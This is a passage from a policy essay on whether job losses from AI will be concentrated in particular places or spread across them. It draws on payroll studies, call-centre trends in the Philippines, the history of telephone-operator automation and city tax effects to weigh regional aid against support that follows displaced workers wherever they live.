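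Among people aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The gap was 15% a year earlier. (The 16% that Sperling cites comes from an earlier edition, which used a different calculation.) Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

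Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence predates generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so a slump in the technology industry can't fully explain it. Similarly, research at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that automatable jobs made up a smaller share of openings at the firms most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release.

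The number of layoffs that employers blame on AI is much smaller. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Employers nationwide lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment is happening in those two ways. Goldman's model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

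The announcements also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, a record, and 1,265 in October. AI's effect on work is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months, so a few large companies and changes in how readily press releases cite AI probably account for much of the drop.

Goldman's latest forecast is that AI could displace about one in 11 workers, up from its earlier 6–7%, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that pattern holds, the mild figures for 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen in a recession. People who have already lost exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over are doing worst (Lichtenberg,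 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). This is compatible with the payroll findings, because young people have trouble getting hired, while older people have trouble finding work again after losing a job.

### Whether exposed places are losing jobs

Very little of this evidence is local. The published payroll results compare workers by age and occupation, so they can't show whether San Jose is doing worse than Toledo.

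San Francisco's job listings fell by 37% between February 2020 and October 2025, the steepest drop of any major American city, according to Axios' *San Francisco's job market slows amid tech layoffs* (2025). Smaller places that rely on health care held up better, as the exposure maps would predict. But listings also fell sharply in Napa and Santa Rosa, which are better known for wine than for software. The comparison starts almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and Moretti told Axios that technology companies had expanded too quickly. AI may have contributed to the decline, but one can't tell from these figures by how much.

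*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 120 regions over six years, but it names no country or dataset and describes the regions as an "illustrative calibration" of a method that others could apply to real statistics. In that calibration, AI exposure is higher in urban regions and goes with higher wages, while exposure to older kinds of automation goes with lower employment, especially in rural regions. The paper gives standard errors for its coefficients, but they are not evidence about any actual place.

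A 2024 OECD report found that about 32% of urban workers in richer countries were exposed to generative AI, compared with 21% of rural workers. Huang's study for the International Monetary Fund found that American commuting zones with more AI exposure had larger falls in the share of people in work between 2010 and 2021. The losses were in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill jobs.

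Another study, which Muro and colleagues cite, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI adoption creates jobs and attracts educated workers. It uses job adverts that ask for AI skills. Counties hiring AI specialists tend to be doing well already, so the result may reflect their existing growth as much as the effects of AI. Huang's study period ends before ChatGPT existed, so it covers other technology. Neither study settles how generative AI is affecting local employment in 2026.

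### Call centres

Call centres are the exception to this even spread of AI-exposed work. A single contract can support hundreds of nearly identical jobs in one building, so losing it is much like a plant closing. The work is also sold to customers elsewhere, so the local multiplier applies and nearby shops lose trade too.

Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Across 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

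That contrast makes a general slump an unlikely cause, though it can't rule out others. Companies are trying to save money with AI. The operator TP, for example, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

Most former call-centre workers in these countries don't reach the better office jobs. Of those who move, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay rises by 7–13%. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

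The Philippines is one of the largest suppliers of this work. Its contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry can grow there despite the global fall if work is arriving from richer countries faster than AI is removing it.

AI could speed up the move of work abroad. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks language tools make it easier to trade labour across borders. In an earlier case, automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

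Whether jobs survive depends on how much extra work arrives. The Straits Times describes a study in which AI assistance let support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, the same number of calls needs 13% fewer people, and the industry must attract 15% more calls to keep its staff. Growth has already slowed. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the national industry body had hoped for 2.5 million jobs across all outsourcing by 2028, but cut its forecast in July 2026 to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The industry had 1.9 million workers in 2025, so the lower figure would mean a decline. American proposals to bring call centres home would also hurt the same towns, regardless of AI's effect.

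Official totals can also hide losses at particular sites. Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them. The outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people at several sites, including Cebu and Iloilo, after the American phone company Verizon ended a contract. Meanwhile, another operator, Concentrix, announced a new site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs. A worker in Iloilo would have to move to another island to benefit, so the old question of whether people will follow jobs also applies to this kind of office work.

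### Construction jobs in other places

AI is also creating jobs, mostly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting the 208,000 announced layoffs from this figure, because the layoffs are a count of announcements while the construction figure is an estimated departure from trend.

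The jobs building data centres also go to different people from those AI displaces, often in different places. Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity. Some are close to exposed cities, as in northern Virginia outside Washington, but others are in places like St. Francisville, a small town in Louisiana where the company Hut 8 is building a large campus. The construction jobs go to electricians, steelworkers and concrete crews, and few laid-off copywriters could do them. These jobs also end when the building is finished, so a town that counts them as a recovery may lose the workers to the next site.

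## How that geography changes the choice

Suppose employers lay off 6,000 people in one area with 60,000 jobs. In a second case, they lay off 6,000 people across 100 areas with 600,000 jobs each, or 60 people per area. With a local multiplier of 0.5, another 3,000 people lose work in both cases, but the losses would be noticeable only in the single area.

| | One small area | Each of 100 large areas |
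|---|---|---|
| Jobs before the layoffs | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| People laid off | 6,000 | 60 |
| Neighbours who lose work | 3,000 | 30 |
| Share of local jobs lost | 15% | 0.015% |
| Openings, if there is one for every 25 jobs | 2,400 | 24,000 |

In the small area, nearly four newly jobless people compete for each opening, and openings will become scarcer as local spending falls. Each large area has about 270 openings for every person the layoffs put out of work. Employers there dismiss several thousand people in an ordinary month, so 90 more would not stand out in the statistics.

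Suppose a government subsidises employers to replace the lost jobs at $100,000 each, a figure between the German and American estimates of cost per job. If one new job in ten goes to a displaced worker, each re-employment costs $1 million. The actual share may be lower, since former factory workers took only about 6% of the new jobs outside manufacturing in the areas that Chinese imports hit. For $1 million, the government could instead pay 100 people the $10,000 maximum that American wage insurance allowed.

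In either the small area or the large ones, $600 million would create 6,000 jobs and perhaps 3,000 more in local shops and services. In the small area, many of the people hired would otherwise have no work. If half of them would otherwise be out of work, the money puts 4,500 people into work at about $133,000 each. In the large areas, most of the people hired would have found another job. If one in ten would otherwise be out of work, the money puts 900 people into work at about $667,000 each. These shares are guesses, but the small area costs less per person put into work as long as a larger share of its new jobs goes to people who would otherwise be out of work.

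### Large labour markets as insurance

A thick labour market is one with many employers and openings for a given skill. Moretti and Yi (2024, *Size Matters*) measured how much it helps displaced workers, using American payroll records for 423,000 people who lost their jobs when 120,000 firms closed between 2011 and 2017. Because people in big cities may be more employable to begin with, they compared workers within the same commuting zone, some from industries that were large there and others from industries that were small. The two groups had similar employment and pay before the closures.

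The table compares a market of about 13,000 workers, larger than 90% of all markets, with one of about 115, larger than only 10%.

| Advantage of the larger market, a year after the closure | High-school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having found a job | 7 points higher | 11 points higher |
| Change in earnings | 7% better | 19% better |
| Chance of having moved to another commuting zone | 22 points lower | 25 points lower |
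| Chance that a new job lasts more than a year | 5 points higher | 10 points higher |

A displaced worker in a large market typically lived within 20 miles of 62 firms in the same narrow industry, compared with two in a small market. Graduates probably gain more from large markets because their skills are more specialised, so finding the right employer matters more. Many office workers exposed to AI are graduates in large cities, so if one insurer or bank lays them off, an income while they search may be all the help they need. But the closures happened while the American economy was growing. A German study by Haller and Heuermann, which Moretti and Yi cite, found that tougher competition for jobs in dense areas outweighed the advantages.

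The pattern in Sweden is similar. After adjusting for differences between workers, Athey and colleagues found that the quarter of places with the heaviest losses had about a seventh of the population density of the quarter with the lightest losses, and 10.4% unemployment compared with 6.3%. Bad local markets hurt already vulnerable workers most. Losing a job hardly changed the chance that someone would go to work in another area.

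They also looked for a simple rule for identifying the people with the most to lose. The best two-criterion rule was to help older workers in routine jobs, and targeting by population density alone did much worse. A national scheme could apply the first rule without choosing regions, and it would cover many of the clerks whose work AI can do.

Savings also help. Most highly exposed workers are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Manning and Aguirre cite Danish research in which households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income. Savings give people time to look for work, though there is little evidence that they lead to better pay. In one study, severance worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without noticeably raising wages.

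Workers with savings can still suffer large losses. Another study they cite found that displaced graduates' wages fell by 20%, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school. The Swedish results show the opposite pattern, with young graduates losing less than 10% of their earnings and older workers with little schooling losing over 40%. The results may differ partly because the Swedish figures include people who found no work at all.

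### When a skill loses value in every city

Moretti and Yi's results, like the evidence behind the adaptive-capacity index, come from closures of individual firms, so they are weak evidence of what happens when AI reduces hiring at all firms.

Suppose each of the 62 nearby firms has a 5% chance of a suitable opening in a given month. A displaced worker has a 96% chance of at least one opening that month, compared with 10% in a market with two firms. If AI cuts openings by nine-tenths everywhere, those chances fall to 27% and 1%. The large market is still far better, but the typical wait there grows from about one month to nearly four, and people from all 62 firms may be applying for the same job.

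Thick markets also help mainly by letting people stay in their line of work. *Thick-Market Effects and Churning in the Labor Market* reports that workers in denser American areas change occupation and industry less often, including after losing a job. That advantage shrinks if AI is eliminating the occupation. Younger workers, however, change occupation more often in denser areas, so a big city may still be a good place for a 25-year-old to find a new career.

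A relocation grant would do little for a translator if translators' pay has fallen in every city, and new local employers would not restore the value of the old skill. Training for another occupation and income during the course would help more, and the worker can receive both in any city.

The scale of the losses matters too. If the scattered layoffs were 100 times larger, each of the 100 large areas would lose 6,000 jobs directly and 3,000 indirectly, or 1.5% of its total. Few areas would then be hiring workers laid off elsewhere, and subsidies that attract employers from other areas would mostly shift job losses to those areas. National measures that increase overall spending and hiring would do more.

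### What happened to telephone operators

Clerical work spread over many cities has disappeared before. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years the company converted more than half of the country's network to dial, usually switching smaller cities all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing between cities to measure the effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

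The study covered about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50–80% after a switch. Nearly all operators were white women born in the United States, and the switch eliminated about 2% of the jobs that young women in this group held.

Feigenbaum and Gross used successive censuses to trace what happened to women already working as operators. Many had changed their surnames when they married, so the economists found them through family trees on a genealogy website. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, then checked whether the gap differed in cities that had switched.

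Ten years later, women who had been operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the share who would otherwise have stayed in the job. Those who had been 26 or older were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The women who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have held. Some moved away, especially the older ones, but this effect was small and imprecisely estimated.

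A government survey published in 1933 described 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had found work with other employers. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help place them, an early, informal kind of portable support.

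Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of 16- to 25-year-olds in work barely changed, rising by 0.03 points (standard error 0.43). Operator jobs had employed an extra 0.66% of this group, so the estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out a loss of that size. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Most of the secretarial growth was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The youngest women were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less.

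This happened without subsidies for new employers. That is encouraging for cities that lose office jobs to AI, and it suggests concentrating help on the people who already hold those jobs. But young women's employment did fall in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, and in cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. The case for regional aid would have been stronger there.

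The comparison with AI has limits. AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switching. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, explains that operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did and that the equipment was at first profitable only in larger markets. An operator in Lawrence could in principle have taken the same job in Lowell and kept it for 14 years. If payroll software improves everywhere at once, a payroll clerk can't keep the same job by moving to another city. Many of the young women who would once have become operators also became typists and secretaries, whose work is now among the most exposed to AI.

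Office computers later affected clerical work more generally. According to Brookings' *Countering the geographical impacts of automation*, places with many routine jobs in 1980, including New York with its clerks and Detroit with its car factories, saw some of the largest shifts into low-paid service work. New York as a city has since pulled ahead of most of the country. The article also predicted that AI would do the most harm in smaller, less-educated places, but Brookings' newer maps contradict this.

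### Well-paid jobs and the city budget

Scattered layoffs could still hurt a large city if the jobs it loses are well paid. Moretti (2010) estimated that each skilled job in a business selling outside the area supported about 2.5 other local jobs, compared with about one for an unskilled job. Suppose a city with 600,000 jobs loses 10,000 programmers. If each lost job eliminated 0.5 other local jobs, the city would lose 15,000 jobs in total, or 2.5% of local employment. If each eliminated 2.5, it would lose 35,000, or nearly 6%.

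The larger figure is probably too high, because van Dijk's reworking of the same study cut its overall multiplier by more than a third. Programmers with savings would also keep spending for a while, as the Danish households did. But the cooks, cleaners and hairdressers who lost work would have less to fall back on, and only a benefit open to everyone would cover them. In a big city they could apply to many other restaurants and salons, so the city would need new employers only if the losses were very large.

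City budgets may be more fragile. Fortune (2026) suggests that a jobless finance worker from the Philadelphia suburbs could become as important in American politics as the laid-off factory worker from Youngstown, Ohio. Philadelphia taxes the wages of people who commute into the city at a little over 3%, so when a commuter loses a $100,000 job there, the city loses more than $3,000 a year. The suburb loses the worker's spending. If the worker's next job is in the suburbs, the city doesn't recover the tax.

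Offices, like houses, remain after the jobs that filled them are gone, and when they sit empty the city also collects less property tax. If a city raises 30% of its revenue from offices and their value falls by 20%, its revenue falls by 6% once assessments catch up. A relocation grant for the finance worker doesn't replace that revenue, and a subsidised employer helps only if it rents an office or pays local tax. A temporary grant to the city government would be more direct. The decline would also make the city cheaper to live in, which would help low-paid workers who had been priced out but hurt recent home buyers.

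Office workers have plenty of political influence. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, who led the research that Fortune describes, thinks they could become a stronger political force than factory workers were if they organised. But the interests of well-paid office workers may differ from those of clerks. A campaign led by former analysts might win generous wage insurance for people on six-figure salaries and little for a secretary in a small state capital.

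### Small clerical centres and remote work

Local aid makes most sense in a small town whose offices depend on one university or state agency. If such a town had 20,000 jobs, including 1,400 of the most vulnerable clerical jobs, losing a third of those 1,400 would cut local employment by more than 2%. The people laid off would be in the kind of small labor market that Moretti and Yi describe, and they would probably have little savings.

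The government is often the employer in these towns, so it has options that steel towns never had. A state could shrink its clerical staff through retirements alone, move clerks into departments that are short of workers, or locate a new agency in the town. This approach resembles the Ruhr's transfers of miners between pits, and it would be cheaper than attracting a private employer after layoffs. School-leavers would still find fewer openings.

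Remote work could make such towns less isolated. A displaced clerk in Laramie, Wyoming, could take a job with a firm in Denver without selling a house or leaving family. Portable support would then not cause the town to lose a household, which removes one of the main objections to such support. The clerk's salary would also come from outside the area, so spending it would support local jobs much as a factory wage does.

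Towns can also recruit remote workers. A programme in Tulsa, Oklahoma, pays them $10,000 to move there. With a multiplier of 0.5 local jobs per newcomer, ten newcomers cost $100,000 and support five jobs, or $20,000 per job. If half of the newcomers would have come anyway, the cost is $40,000 per job. That still compares well with most American tax incentives, although the new jobs would mostly be in shops and restaurants.

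But jobs that people can do entirely on a computer are also the ones AI is most likely to affect. Employers can fill them from anywhere, so the clerk in Laramie would compete with applicants from Chicago and perhaps Manila. Remote work could therefore weaken the protection that big cities offer while giving small towns access to a shrinking number of jobs. When a firm lays off remote staff, the losses may be spread across dozens of towns, and a programme that requires a minimum number of layoffs in one place would miss them.

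Manning and Aguirre expect local markets to keep mattering as remote work spreads. Many jobs still must be done in person, professional contacts remain concentrated in particular cities, and many workers cannot easily move. The need to work in person seems especially strong for medical secretaries and receptionists, who deal with patients and visitors as well as documents.

### Could AI create more places like Youngstown?

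*Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* (Jick and Usher, November 2026) uses Youngstown as a symbol of what can happen when the country does nothing while markets force abrupt change on a community. In September 1977 the owners of one of the city's largest steelworks announced that most of the plant would close, and other mills closed within a few years. The city's population fell from about 140,000 in 1970 to about 60,000 in 2020.

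Most large cities would have to lose a very large share of their office jobs to follow the same path. In a city of 600,000 jobs, perhaps 150,000 would be in the most exposed quarter of occupations. To lose a tenth of its jobs directly, as in the hypothetical small area, the city would have to lose 40% of those 150,000, with no new jobs to offset the losses.

Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers. Spread over ten years, that would mean about 5,500 people a year in this city, roughly as many as employers there already dismiss every month or two. Whether the city would be hurt as badly as Youngstown therefore depends heavily on how fast the layoffs come. If firms waited for a recession and then made five years' worth of layoffs, about 27,000 people would lose their jobs within months, when few employers were hiring.

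The warning is more convincing for smaller places with one main source of office work. In a town with a large call centre, for example, losing one contract is much like a plant closing. Regional aid arranged before the closure, as in Germany's lignite regions, would be worth considering in these places.

Some places could decline without losing many jobs to AI. Orrell (2025), in *AI and American Dynamism*, reads the exposure maps in two ways. In the first, regions hurt by factory automation and trade escape this time. In the second, workers in big cities learn to use AI from one another and attract new firms, while less exposed regions fall further behind and lose their most skilled young people. That decline would be slow, with no layoffs for a displacement programme to respond to. Orrell proposes spreading AI training through schools, local governments and community colleges outside the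 big cities.

Data centres may not close the gap. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, distinguishes communities that get buildings and equipment but few jobs from those that get highly educated staff. He expects the most visible differences AI creates to be between places rather than between people.

### Signs that would favour each approach

Governments can watch what happens to displaced workers and the areas around them, and move money accordingly, instead of deciding in advance whether to target places or people.

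| What to measure | Favours portable support | Favours regional aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 25–54 in work locally | Falls no more than the national average | Falls several points further |
| Openings that displaced workers could fill | Plenty within commuting distance | Few nearby, and most people do not move |
| Earnings of displaced workers who move | Recover faster than those of similar people who stay | No better than those of similar people who stay |
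| Jobs in local shops and services | Steady | Falling soon after the office layoffs |
| Who fills subsidised jobs | Mostly newcomers or people who already had work | Mostly residents who were out of work |

If openings for an occupation shrink in every region at once, neither a moving grant nor a new local employer in the same line of work will help much. Officials would see fewer job adverts, and displaced workers would take longer to find work even in the largest cities. Money would then be better spent on income support and training for a different occupation, with national spending to raise demand if unemployment is rising generally. A city whose main problem is lost tax revenue needs help with its budget, whatever happens to its displaced workers.

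The trigger for regional aid also matters. Kilmer's definition of distress, an employment rate five points below the national average, mostly covers places that have struggled for decades. It would exclude a city whose rate fell from 85% to 80% in a year if the national rate were also about 80%, but a rule based on the size of the fall would include that city. If regional aid began whenever a commuting zone's rate dropped three points more than the country's within two years, the small area in the hypothetical would easily meet the threshold, and all 100 large ones would fall far short of it.

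Two years is a long time to be out of work, so officials would need an earlier warning. People file unemployment claims every week, and a state that recorded each claimant's former occupation and home county could spot concentrated job losses within a month or two. The state would also have to track employment among people in their early twenties, many of whom would not appear in the claims because they have not lost a job.
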